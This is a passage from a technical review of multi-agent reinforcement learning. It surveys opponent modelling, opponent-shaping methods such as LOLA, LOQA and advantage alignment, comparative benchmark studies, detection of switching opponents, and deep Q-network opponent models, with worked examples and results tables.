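- Two players raced to collect coins on a grid. On a 5×5 board an ordinary Q-table would need about 1.6 million entries, so each learner used a linear function instead, which needs 400 weights for an independent Q-learner. A level-2 learner did better than an independent one, and replacing the linear function with a neural network brought no significant improvement.

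### Guessing the wrong level

When the adversary was also a level-2 learner, both players ended up choosing each box half the time, which is the equilibrium. A level-3 learner could exploit this adversary but not a level-1 one.

Suppose the learner has chosen box 1 in 60% of rounds, and the prize has been in box 2 in 60% of rounds. A level-2 adversary expects the learner to choose the box where the prize usually is, so it puts the prize in box 1. A level-3 learner predicts this and chooses box 1. But a level-1 adversary considers only how often the learner has chosen each box, so it puts the prize in box 2, and the level-3 learner loses 50.

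Gallego and colleagues therefore let the learner keep several models of the opponent at once. Each model has a count that goes up by one whenever the model correctly predicts the opponent's move. The learner weights the models' predictions in proportion to these counts. In the two-box game, a learner with a level-1 and a level-2 model put most of its weight on the correct one.

Although this rule is called Bayesian, it reacts more slowly than Bayes' rule would. If one model is right 95% of the time and the other 50%, the weights settle at about 66% and 34%, while Bayes' rule would soon put nearly all the weight on the better model. The counts also give old rounds as much weight as new ones. If the opponent changes after 1,000 rounds so that the two success rates swap, the weights take another 1,000 rounds to become equal. A forget factor would shorten this delay, but the weighting rule does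 not include one.

A 2026 revision of the paper uses repeated matching pennies to compare this type-based learner with MBOM, a deep-learning method that also mixes several models of the opponent. The learner wins or loses 1 each round, and equilibrium play earns 0 on average.

| Opponent | Type-based learner | MBOM |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy | 0.45 | About the same |
| Naive learner | 0.42 | 0.37 |
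| Learner that reasons about its opponent | 0.86 | 0.14 |

An average of 0.86 means that the type-based learner guessed the reasoning opponent's move correctly 93% of the time. It had two models, one that tracked move frequencies and one that treated the opponent as level 1. The opponent was so predictable that one of these models probably fitted it closely. The test therefore shows how much the method gains when it has a good model of the opponent, but is weaker evidence of how it performs when none of its models fit. Independent Q-learning exploited none of the three opponents.

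### Exploiting a known Q-learner

A level-k learner predicts what the opponent has learned, but in a one-state game it never chooses a move for its effect on what the opponent will learn next. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) measured how much a player could gain by choosing moves for that effect. Its strategic player knows the payoffs, the opponent's learning rate and its starting values, and sees both moves, so it can track the opponent's Q-table exactly. With that table as the state, the opponent's learning becomes part of an ordinary MDP, which the player solves after dividing the range of each Q-value into 100 intervals.

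In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two Q-learners cooperated about 95% of the time. When a strategic player replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60% and that player's discounted reward rose from 0.104 to 0.205. In a random zero-sum game with four actions each, the strategic player's reward rose from 0.447 to 0.534. Littman had suspected that an opponent could manipulate an adaptive learner, and these results support him, at least for an opponent that knows almost everything about the learner. Manipulation need not be harmful. In a three-player game where all players had the same interests, one strategic player raised the group's average reward from 0.159 to 0.240.

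### From LOLA to LOQA

Researchers call the deliberate influencing of another agent's learning "opponent shaping". The idea began with Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, whose method is known as LOLA. Their agents adjust the parameters of a policy directly instead of reading it off a Q-table. A naive learner of this kind moves its parameters in whichever direction raises its own expected reward, as if the other player were fixed. A LOLA learner maximises the reward it would get after the opponent has taken one naive learning step. With one parameter θ per player, expected rewards V₁ and V₂, and step sizes δ and η, its update is:

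θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) ]

The first term is the naive update. In the second, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the learner gains if the opponent's parameter rises, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how the learner's policy changes the direction in which the opponent learns.

In 50 runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of naive learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA learners learned something close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. But LOLA's update needs the opponent's rewards and its policy parameters, or an estimate of them. It also assumes that the opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA learners play each other.

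*LOQA* (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness; Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) replaces the opponent's learning step with the assumption that the opponent makes move o in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q₂(s,o)), where Q₂ is the opponent's action value. Those values depend on how the learner will respond, so the learner can change them by changing its policy.

Take the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Suppose the learner cooperates with probability c after the opponent cooperates and with probability d after it defects, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Cooperating costs the opponent 1 now, whatever the learner does. It also raises the learner's chance of cooperating next round by c − d, which is worth 3 to the opponent if it happens. The opponent's value for cooperating therefore exceeds its value for defecting by:

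−1 + 0.9 × 3 × (c − d)

If the learner ignores what the opponent does, c equals d, the difference is −1 and the opponent cooperates 27% of the time. If the learner plays tit-for-tat, the difference is 1.7 and the opponent cooperates 85% of the time. A LOQA learner follows the gradient of this effect. Its update is:

Σ_t A_t ∇ [ log π(a_t|s_t) + log p̂(o_t|s_t) ]

The learner's advantage, A_t, is how much better the moves at time t turned out for the learner than its average from that state. The term with π is the usual update, which makes the learner's own successful actions more likely. The term with p̂, the modelled opponent, changes the learner's policy so that opponent moves that helped the learner become more valuable to the opponent. LOQA gets this gradient from ordinary samples of play, without simulating the opponent's learning steps.

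After about 15 minutes of training on one graphics processor, LOQA agents played something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In the harder Coin Game, two players on a small grid gain from taking any coin but lose when the other player takes a coin of their colour. LOQA agents earned 0.30 a step against each other, close to the 0.35 that two players earn by always cooperating, and lost only 0.05 against a player that always defects. POLA, a refinement of LOLA, lost slightly less (0.03) but took eight hours to train, compared with two for LOQA.

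The difference was greater on larger grids. Every LOQA run on grids up to 6×6 met the strictest standard for cooperating without being easily exploited, while every run of POLA and of M-FOS, which learns to shape opponents by playing against many learners, failed it on grids larger than 3×3. The comparison somewhat favours LOQA, because Aghajohari and colleagues set the standard with LOQA's high scores in mind and ran the other two methods with the same settings on every grid. LOQA also trained against copies and earlier versions of itself, so its opponents fitted its assumption unusually well. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that LOQA cannot shape an opponent that does not act on its own action values.

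Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, reproduced the prisoner's dilemma result in one of three runs with the settings in the LOQA paper and in none of three with those in the released code. Six runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the method is sensitive to details.

### Chicken

Gallego and colleagues played their learners against LOQA and WoLF-PHC in repeated Chicken. Each cell gives the learner's reward, then the opponent's.

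| | Opponent yields | Opponent dares |
|---|---|---|
| Learner yields | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Learner dares | 1, −2 | −4, −4 |

Daring is better for the learner only if the opponent yields more than two thirds of the time. LOQA learned to always dare, the policy that Shoham and colleagues recommended against a player that learns its best response. The table shows the outcome each pairing settled on and what the learner earned per round.

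| Learner | Against WoLF-PHC | Against LOQA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learner | Not reported | Yields, −2 |
| Level 1 | Yields, −2 | Yields, −2 |
| Level 2 | Dares, 1 | Both dare, −4 |
| Type-based | Not reported | Yields, −2 |

A level-2 learner predicts that its opponent will adapt and give way. WoLF-PHC does, but LOQA predicts the same of the learner, so neither gives way and both keep receiving −4. The type-based learner infers that LOQA will not give way, so it gives way itself and receives −2, the most it can get against a player that always dares.

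Gallego and colleagues conclude that no fixed level is best and that the practical advantage comes from choosing among models. The Chicken results support the first point better than the second. The type-based learner earned no more against LOQA than an independent Q-learner did, and Gallego and colleagues did not report whether it can also beat WoLF-PHC. They also say that the advantage extends to modern shaping methods in general, but their evidence comes from LOQA and POLA in one small game, with a simplified LOQA that uses exact averages instead of sampled play.

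Lee and colleagues found the same kind of deadlock in a tournament with different payoffs, where players get 3 each if both yield and nothing if both dare. M-FOS earned 0.06 a round against SHAPER, another method that learns to shape its opponent over many matches, and SHAPER earned 0.26. Against a naive learner, each earned about 3.9. The naive learner still came second of seven overall, because it yielded and earned about 1 a round against the players that deadlocked with each other.

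### Advantage alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified LOQA further. They dropped the part of the exponential formula that makes the opponent's probabilities add up to one. What remains is an ordinary policy update with a modified advantage:

A*_t = A_t + βγ (Σ_k<t γ^(t−k) A_k) B_t

B_t is the opponent's advantage at time t, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets is a discounted record of how well the interaction has gone for the learner so far. The learner favours actions that help the opponent if it has gone well and actions that hurt the opponent if it has gone badly.

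For example, suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and an action has an advantage of −0.5 for the learner and 1 for the opponent. If the learner's advantage in the previous round was 2 and there were no earlier rounds, the modified advantage is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 1 = 1.12, so the learner becomes more likely to take the action. If the previous advantage was −2, the modified advantage is −2.12 and the learner becomes less likely to take it.

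Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA's shaping term has the same form except for one extra factor, and that LOLA's can take a similar form under certain conditions on the policy. They also proved that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so it does not push players away from an equilibrium they have reached.

Their agents did about as well as LOQA's in the Coin Game. In Commons Harvest, seven players share apple bushes that stop regrowing if stripped. Their agent scored 1.63 there, on a scale where a random player scores 0 and a purely exploitative one scores 1. The next best method scored 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, a selection the benchmark's rules allow, so it does not show how a typical run would do.

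The method needs the opponent's advantages, and therefore its rewards. In a negotiation test, Duque and colleagues made both players' valuations public because their method would otherwise have had an unfair edge. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the prisoner's dilemma result in any of six runs. No code was available for that experiment, so they rebuilt the method on LOQA's code, and their reconstruction may have caused the failure.

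Other researchers have nevertheless adopted the method because it takes little compute. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies a version for more than two players, which sums the advantages of all the other players.

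### Shaping without a fixed model of the opponent

All of these methods share a structure that *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) makes explicit. The opponent has an internal state that determines its behaviour, the learner's actions change that state, and the learner follows the gradient through the change. In LOLA, the state is the opponent's policy parameters. In the 2026 method, it is the opponent's beliefs, which take fewer numbers to describe and follow a known update rule.

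A wrong assumption about how the state changes can be worse than having no model. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) warns that the detailed gradients LOLA-type methods compute from an inaccurate model of the opponent's learning can be harmful. Two recent methods avoid specifying such a model.

Lee and colleagues trained a neural network, DUOS, to act as an agent's learning rule. After each match of 20 rounds, it takes the agent's policy and rewards and the opponent's moves as input, and outputs a change to the agent's policy. It has no access to the opponent's rewards, parameters or learning rule. The researchers trained it to maximise the agent's reward over 100 matches against copies of itself, naive learners and simple fixed strategies, and later against opponents trained to exploit it.

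In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing DUOS cooperated in 92.9% of rounds by the end of 50 matches, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of rounds by the end. The success did not carry over to the Coin Game, where DUOS's learning rule was almost the same as ordinary policy learning.

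Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, instead trained agents with memory against varied opponents in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy that responds to the previous round. The agent had to infer from the moves which kind of opponent it faced. It learned to identify a fixed strategy and switch to the best response within a single game, without changing its network's weights.

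This quick adaptation makes the agents exploitable, since an opponent can reward or punish them within a game to make them cooperate. Weis and colleagues found that when two agents both learn to do this, the mutual pressure leads them to cooperate. In two control experiments, the agents defected both when they were told who their opponent was and when they were trained against only one other learner, so having to identify the opponent seems essential to the effect.

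## Tests across many games and against opponents that switch

Researchers who propose a learning method usually test it on a few games against one or two rivals. Littman used a single soccer game, and Tesauro used only rock-paper-scissors. Three larger studies tested many methods on the same games and give a better idea of whether opponent-aware learners beat independent Q-learning in general.

### Matrix games: plain Q-learning comes first

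Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, ran 11 methods on 600 two-player matrix games. They drew the games from 13 families, with two to ten actions per player, and rescaled all rewards to between 0 and 1. Every method played every other method and a copy of itself in every game, for a total of 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and only the last 10,000 counted.

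Independent Q-learning had the highest average reward, 0.714. RV_σ(t), which adjusts a mixed strategy in the direction that raises its own reward, averaged 0.710, and the difference could be due to chance. Both did significantly better than the other nine. A player that chose at random averaged 0.480.

Zawadzki and colleagues also checked whether each method was dominated, meaning that one other method earned more against every opponent. They repeated this check on 10,000 random subsamples of their matches. The last column shows how often each method was dominated.

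| Method | How it plays | Beaten by one rival against every opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores the opponent's moves | 0% |
| RV_σ(t) | Follows its own reward gradient | 0% |
| Determined | Always plays its part in the equilibrium that pays it most | 0% |
| GSA | Follows its reward gradient with added noise | 0.4% |
| AWESOME | Plays a best response to opponents that seem stationary, otherwise an equilibrium | 10.8% |
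| Meta | Switches between best response, a stubborn equilibrium strategy and safe play | 28.8% |
| Fictitious play | Best response to the opponent's counted moves | 35.9% |
| GIGA-WoLF | Follows its reward gradient, faster when losing | 54.1% |
| Minimax-Q | Safe mix from learned joint-action values | 100% |
| Random | Equal probabilities | 100% |

The eleventh method, a variant of minimax-Q that first discards dominated actions, also failed every time.

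Fictitious play was the entrant most similar to opponent modelling Q-learning, and it earned less than Q-learning even though it knew the payoffs from the start. This was partly because of dispersion games, which reward players for choosing different actions. Two copies of fictitious play can keep choosing the same action as each other and switching at the same time, much like the agents who kept missing each other at the two meeting places. In 440 runs, a method chose exactly the wrong action in every recorded round. Nearly half of these runs were dispersion games in which fictitious play, or one of the two methods that include it, played a copy of itself.

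Minimax-Q earned less than a safe strategy guarantees in 28.9% of its runs, compared with 1.8% for Q-learning. Zawadzki and colleagues suspect that minimax-Q had trouble learning the payoffs accurately, especially against a copy of itself, because cautious play reveals too few of them.

The stubborn "determined" player did well because opponents that learn adapt to it, as Shoham and colleagues explained in their discussion of chicken. It was the best choice against RV_σ(t) and among the best against Q-learning.

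The study is strong evidence that Q-learning earns well once play has settled, but little evidence of how quickly it adapts when an opponent changes. Most opponents had stopped changing by the last 10,000 rounds. GIGA-WoLF's matches were the least stable, yet even in 87% of those the mix of moves stayed the same throughout the recorded rounds. These conditions suited independent Q-learning, which finds a best response to a stationary opponent. Its learning rate had fallen to 0.01 and it had almost stopped exploring, so it would probably have responded slowly to a sudden change.

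Zawadzki and colleagues did not tune the methods, which may also have favoured Q-learning because it has only three settings, all easy to choose. They did not test Nash-Q or Hyper-Q.

### Unfamiliar partners

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, asked how learners perform alongside partners that use a different algorithm and have had no chance to agree on anything beforehand. They compared five methods:

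- joint-action learning (JAL), which counts the other players' moves;
- conditional joint-action learning (CJAL), which keeps separate counts for each of its own actions;
- WoLF-PHC;
- regret matching, which favours actions that would have earned more in the past;
- Nash-Q.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had each pair of methods play all 78 structurally different games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. The players agree on the best outcome in 21 of these games. Each pair played each game 50 times, with 100,000 rounds per run. The researchers then generated 500 random three-player games and placed each method with two randomly chosen partners. They measured rewards over the last fifth of each run, with the outcomes ranked from 1 upward.

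| Method | Players agree on the best outcome (maximum 4) | Players disagree (maximum 4) | Three players (maximum 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAL | 3.99 | 3.01 | 5.80 |
| CJAL | 3.98 | 3.03 | 5.79 |
| Nash-Q | 3.98 | 3.04 | 5.76 |
| WoLF-PHC | 3.94 | 3.04 | 5.74 |
| Regret matching | 3.91 | 3.03 | 5.73 |

Counting the other player's moves helped slightly when the players agreed on the best outcome. The differences in the other two columns are not statistically significant. Nash-Q did well in the first column partly because it kept playing its part of an equilibrium until the other player joined it, but it was the only method that needed to see the other players' rewards.

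CJAL was better for the group. When two players preferred different outcomes, it reached a Pareto-optimal outcome in 80.5% of runs, compared with 76% to 78% for the others. But it reached a Nash equilibrium least often. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy concluded that no algorithm was clearly best, and that the choice depends on whether a designer cares more about equilibrium or total reward.

The test did not include independent Q-learning, so it cannot show whether counting moves beats ignoring them. WoLF-PHC is the nearest substitute, since it learns values only for its own actions, and its deficit was about 1% in the first group of games. The test also did not measure learning speed, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy gave as their reason for not tuning the settings.

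### Games with many states

Minimax-Q, friend-Q and their relatives differ most in how they value the next state, which a learner never has to do in a matrix game. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games* (Bab and Brafman, 2008) compared such methods on small grids. It tested friend-Q, R-max and Wang and Sandholm's optimal adaptive learning in games where the players shared all rewards, and minimax-Q, WoLF-PHC and R-max in games where one player's gain was the other's loss. Runs lasted from one million to 30 million steps, and the main measure was average reward per step.

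In one shared-reward game, two agents have to move a heavy object together. Taking it to the near corner earns 27 in three steps, and taking it to the far corner earns 80 in eight, which is slightly more per step. When the agents explored at random times independently of each other, friend-Q settled on the near corner in all 100 runs, because they could reach the far corner only if both explored at once. When they explored in unison, friend-Q found the far corner in all 100 runs, as did R-max. Both versions of friend-Q valued the next state in the same way, so how the agents explored mattered more here than how they valued the next state.

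R-max did well only when paired with a copy of itself. It explores by a fixed plan that its partner must also follow, and every mixed pair that included it did much worse than friend-Q paired with optimal adaptive learning. Even that pair earned only 2.3 per step in a noisy version of the object game, where two R-max agents came close to the optimum of 3.8.

The competitive games gave a clearer ranking. In one, an attacker tries to get past a defender on a 3×3 grid. Two copies of minimax-Q came within 0.5 per step of the equilibrium value in a million steps, and two copies of WoLF-PHC reached it in about 1.5 million. Minimax-Q did very badly against WoLF-PHC. Against R-max, WoLF-PHC usually earned more than the equilibrium value until R-max had learned to play an equilibrium.

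Bab and Brafman attribute this to WoLF-PHC's smaller table and its best-response play, which earns higher rewards during learning. Minimax-Q plays an equilibrium of a game it has not yet learned, and a different kind of learner need not play the matching equilibrium strategy. They also started minimax-Q's table at zero, a choice Uther and Veloso found damaging, and concede that this may explain some of its poor results. When they removed the small rewards that had led WoLF-PHC towards the best place to attack, it earned less than the equilibrium value against R-max throughout learning.

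As in the Hexcer tests, the learners in these matches play each other from the start. Bab and Brafman warn that an opponent could play a decoy strategy until WoLF-PHC's learning has slowed and then switch to a best response, but they did not test such an opponent.

### Detecting a switch

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, by Pablo Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, sorts methods by how they deal with an opponent that changes. It puts fictitious play and joint-action learning in the same group as independent Q-learning, because all three assume a stationary opponent. WoLF-PHC belongs to a group that forgets old experience. Minimax-Q, Nash-Q and Hyper-Q prepare for a particular type of opponent, and level-k learners reason about the opponent's reasoning. The remaining group learns a model of the current opponent and replaces that model when the opponent switches.

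One of these methods, MDP-CL, came from Hernandez-Leal and other researchers in 2014. It works as follows.

1. Play random moves for a set number of rounds and record how the opponent responds.
2. Build an MDP from the record, with the most recent moves of both players as the state. Solve it and follow the best policy.
3. While following that policy, build a second model from the new rounds.
4. After a set number of rounds, compare the two models. If they differ by more than a threshold, discard both and return to step 1. Otherwise, keep the policy.

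Because the state includes recent moves, the learner can discover that an opponent playing tit-for-tat rewards cooperation.

The doorway example shows the delay and false alarms that come with detecting a switch. Suppose the other robot has yielded 80% of the time for 1,000 encounters and then drops to 30%, so that going earns −0.5 on average and waiting earns 2. The learner compares models every 20 encounters and restarts if the share of yielding has changed by more than 0.25. If the other robot had not changed, only about 0.3% of comparisons would trigger a restart. When all 20 encounters come after the change, the learner restarts 98% of the time, and it then has to explore for another 20 encounters.

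| Learner | Encounters before it settles on waiting | Expected total reward over the first 40 encounters after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent model with lifetime counts, no detection | About 2,000 | −20 |
| MDP-CL with windows of 20 | 40 | 5 |
| Opponent model with a 10% step | 11 | 52.5 |
| Independent Q-learning, learning rate 0.1 | 11 | 52.5 |

Detecting a switch helps a learner that would otherwise rely on old counts, but steadily forgetting them works better in a game this simple. Detection should help more in games with many states, because a detector can discard the old data for every state at once.

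Hernandez-Leal and colleagues later reduced both parts of the delay with DriftER. It detects a switch without waiting for a second model, by tracking how often its current model mispredicts the opponent's moves. At the doorway, that error rate would rise from 20% to 70%. DriftER also explores with R-max instead of random moves, and it is guaranteed to detect switches with high probability.

BPR+ stores the models it has learned, so it can skip relearning when the opponent returns to an old strategy. It extends Bayesian policy reuse (BPR), which starts with a set of known situations and uses Bayes' rule to infer which one it is in. Suppose the doorway learner has two models of the other robot, one that yields 80% of the time and one that yields 30%, and assigns 99% probability to the first. If the robot switches to 30%, the learner needs about nine encounters to start waiting. But if it has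 applied Bayes' rule without limit for 1,000 encounters before the switch, the probability it assigns to the old strategy is so close to 1 that it needs about 900. Such a learner has to cap its probabilities, just as a counting learner has to limit its memory.

*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) tested recognition of this kind against an opponent that switched at random among fixed strategies and kept each one for 200 episodes. BPR and the paper's own method, Bayes-ToMoP, both identified the current strategy quickly and accurately. They had plenty of time to do so, so the test shows that recognition works under good conditions. Bayes-ToMoP also models opponents that reason about the learner. It did much better than a neural network version of BPR+ against such opponents, and slightly worse against the simple switching opponent.

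### When the switch is hard to see

A learner can detect a switch only if the opponent's new strategy produces different behavior while the learner follows its current policy. Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma always defects, and the learner has correctly learned to defect. If the opponent changes to tit-for-tat, it still answers every defection with a defection, so the learner's predictions remain perfect. The learner keeps earning 1 a round when it could earn 3 by cooperating. The survey describes a remedy called R-max#, which resets its knowledge of any action it has not tried recently and so tries that action again.

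Poker has a related problem, because players often fold without showing their cards. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) tests an opponent that drops an exploitable habit halfway through the data, with no sign of the change in its publicly visible play. When the learner fitted its model to all the hands, the gap between its predicted value and its actual value against the changed opponent grew from 0.38 to 0.51 as the data increased. Fitting only recent hands kept the gap at about zero for every amount of data. The method's guaranteed minimum held in all 90 cases, because the guarantee covers every possible opponent.

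### Frequent switches and slow drift

According to *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024), detectors such as MDP-CL, DriftER and BPR+ also assume that the opponent's policy stays fixed for several episodes, because an opponent that switched more often would be hard to model and would seem to play at random. In the doorway example, MDP-CL would have no time to use what it had learned about a robot that changed its habits every 40 encounters. The paper proposes a method that uses a running estimate of error to detect switches in real time.

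A drifting opponent causes a different failure. Suppose the other robot's rate of yielding falls steadily from 80% to 30% over 1,000 encounters. The learner should keep choosing to go until the rate reaches 47%, after about 670 encounters. With the same windows and threshold as before, the detector has an even chance of triggering a restart by the time the rate reaches 65%, when going is still worth 4.75. The restart requires 20 encounters of random play, which loses about 27 in reward, and the new model starts to go out of date immediately. An opponent model with a 10% step would follow this drift closely without restarts.

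A stricter threshold would prevent some of these false alarms, but it would also cause real switches to be missed. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) measured this trade-off in bandit problems, where a learner without an opponent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. It tested two detectors at a range of settings, with 30 runs of 24,000 rounds at each. At settings where the detectors caught nearly every real switch, their false-alarm rates were between 0.60 and 0.90 when the rewards only drifted. With a strict threshold, one detector missed half of the real switches and still had a false-alarm rate of 0.27. The other had few false alarms only at settings where it caught 30% of real switches or none.

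The paper used these detectors as rivals to its own method, so the comparison may have been biased against them. But it varied their settings to check that it had not handicapped them, and no setting did well on both tests. A learning opponent will often drift, since a learner such as WoLF-PHC changes its strategy in small steps. Recency weighting is the safer choice against such opponents, while detection suits opponents that keep a few distinct strategies and hold each one for a long time.

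## Opponent models in deep Q-networks

A table works for Littman's 760-state soccer grid, but a battle in a video game has far too many states for a learner to visit each one. A deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues presented in its standard form in 2015, replaces the table with a neural network that takes a description of the state as input and outputs a value for each action. All states share the same weights, so an update in one state also changes the values of similar states.

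### Replaying old experience

A DQN stores each experience (state, action, reward and next state) in a replay memory, which may hold a million of them. It trains on small batches drawn at random from this memory and adjusts its weights θ to reduce the squared gap between its current value and the usual Q-learning target:

[ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b;θ⁻) − Q(s,a;θ) ]²

The weights θ⁻ belong to an older copy of the network, which the learner updates only at intervals so that the target does not change at every step. Random batches of past experience are more varied than a run of consecutive moves, and the learner can use each experience many times.

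Replay also makes the learner slower to respond when its opponent changes. Suppose the doorway robot's replay memory holds its last 10,000 attempts to go, and the network fits their average reward. When the other robot drops from yielding 80% of the time to 30%, new attempts gradually replace old ones and the average falls from 7 towards −0.5. It takes about 6,700 attempts to fall below 2, the value of waiting, whereas a table with a learning rate of 0.1 needed 11.

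Some early researchers therefore switched replay off or kept only recent experience. Foerster and colleagues tested training without replay in StarCraft battles where a separate network controls each soldier. It performed worst because the networks overfitted to their own current behavior once exploration faded. Plain replay did better, even though much of its data came from partners whose behavior had since changed.

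They also tried correcting the old data by weighting each stored experience. The weight is the probability that the partners would make the recorded moves now, divided by the probability that they would have made them then. At the doorway, an old experience in which the other robot yielded gets a weight of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and an old collision gets 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. The weighted average of the old rewards is then 0.8 × 0.375 × 10 − 0.2 × 3.5 × 5 = −0.5, which is the correct new value.

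In StarCraft the correction helped only slightly. Late in training the partners rarely explored, so most recorded moves had become very unlikely and few experiences carried much weight. The labels described earlier, which give the training iteration and exploration rate, worked better, and adding the correction to them did not improve results further. Networks with a memory of the current battle needed less help, because they could partly infer from their partners' random-looking moves that an experience came from early in training.

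The weights also require the other agents' action probabilities. A designer who trains a whole team has these, but a learner facing a rival would have to estimate them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends labels with this kind of information, which can also include the version of an agent's policy, but a rival's policy version is equally hard to obtain.

A network that takes the opponent's move as an input estimates Q(s,a,o), so an old experience remains a valid sample of the reward and the next state. The learner must still predict the opponent's next move to estimate the value of that state. In *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2023) let each learner keep copies of the other players' Q-functions to make this prediction. Where that is impossible, they suggest using the other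 players' last moves, which amounts to an opponent model with a memory of one move.

### DRON: experts in place of opponent moves

*Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first DQN built around an opponent model, the Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network (DRON). The paper draws directly on Uther and Veloso, citing them for the claim that treating opponents as part of the world can slow an agent's response to opponents that adapt.

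An opponent-modelling Q-learner values an action at Σ_o p(o|s) Q(s,a,o). The main version of DRON keeps this weighted sum but replaces the opponent's moves with a small number K of "expert" networks:

Q(s,a) = Σ_i w_i Q_i(s,a)

Each expert estimates the value of every action in the current state. A separate gating network uses features of the opponent's behaviour to set the weights w_i, which add up to 1. Training doesn't specify what each expert should represent, but He and colleagues intend each one to capture a type of opponent strategy, which may be a whole style of play.

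At the doorway, one expert might value going at 7 and another at −0.5, while both value waiting at 2. The robot should then go whenever the gating network puts more than a third of the weight on the first expert. A change in the weights can therefore change the robot's behaviour without it relearning any values.

DRON-concat, a simpler version without experts, joins the opponent features to the state features and feeds both into the last layers of a single network.

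The opponent features in the soccer test were mostly counts. They included how often the opponent had made each of five kinds of move, such as approaching the learner or standing still, and how often the learner had lost the ball to it. They also included the opponent's latest move. The network thus still uses the tabular method's frequencies, as an input.

The test used a 6×9 grid. The reward was 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one, and a game without a goal after 100 steps was a draw. The opponent followed hand-written rules and chose between two modes at random before each game. In the attacking mode it beat a random player in 99.86% of games. In the defensive mode it won 32% and drew 58%.

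Over the last ten rounds of training, the version with experts averaged 0.675, DRON-concat 0.660, and a plain DQN 0.616. The next table splits the results by the opponent's mode. Its last column gives the scores of plain DQNs each trained against only one mode, which He and colleagues treat as the best achievable.

| Opponent's mode | Plain DQN | DRON-concat | DRON with experts | Trained on this mode alone |
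|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking | 0.811 | 0.875 | 0.870 | 0.897 |
| Defensive | 0.498 | 0.493 | 0.486 | 0.504 |

The whole gain came from games against the attacking opponent. The plain network was already close to the best score against the defensive one. Specialising was risky, since the network trained only against the defensive opponent averaged −0.272 against the attacking one.

Most of the gain probably came from the extra input. The plain network received only the current positions and who had the ball, not a record of what the opponent had been doing. Adding that record in DRON-concat raised the average by 0.044, and the experts added only another 0.015.

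A second test used quiz bowl, a trivia contest in which players can buzz in to answer before the question is finished. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 5. DRON with experts averaged 1.29 points per question, compared with 0.95 for the plain DQN. The difference was largest against players who buzzed late. The plain network had adjusted to the majority, who buzzed fairly early, so it buzzed early against everyone.

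DRON keeps the assumption that the opponent follows one fixed strategy throughout a game. The soccer opponent had two fixed modes, changed mode only between games, and never learned. The quiz opponents were recordings of human players, so they could not react to the learner. He et al. reported average rewards but did not measure how many moves DRON needed to recognise the opponent's mode.

### DPIQN: predicting the opponent as a side task

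DRON's designers had to choose its opponent features by hand. Hong, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced DPIQN, a network that learns these features from images of the game. DPIQN is trained to predict the opponent's next move as a side task, and the features it develops for this prediction feed into its estimate of the Q-values. It needs data on the opponent's moves only during training. A second version, DRPIQN, adds a memory of earlier images.

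The network minimises λL_Q + L_PI, where L_Q is the ordinary DQN error, L_PI is the prediction error and λ = 1/√L_PI. A network that assigns equal probability to five moves has a prediction error of about 1.61, so λ is about 0.79. When the error falls to 0.04, λ is 5. Training therefore gives more weight to predicting the opponent at first and more weight to the Q-values later.

Hong and colleagues used a similar soccer game with a two-mode opponent. Both of their networks averaged 0.999, winning nearly every game, while a plain DQN averaged −0.063. That gap is weak evidence about opponent modelling, because the plain DQN performed unusually poorly. The plain DQN in the DRON test reached 0.616 in a similar game, although it received coordinates instead of images.

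A better comparison is with versions of DPIQN trained without the adaptive weight λ or without the prediction task. They reached the same average training reward as the full version, about 0.8, but took much longer.

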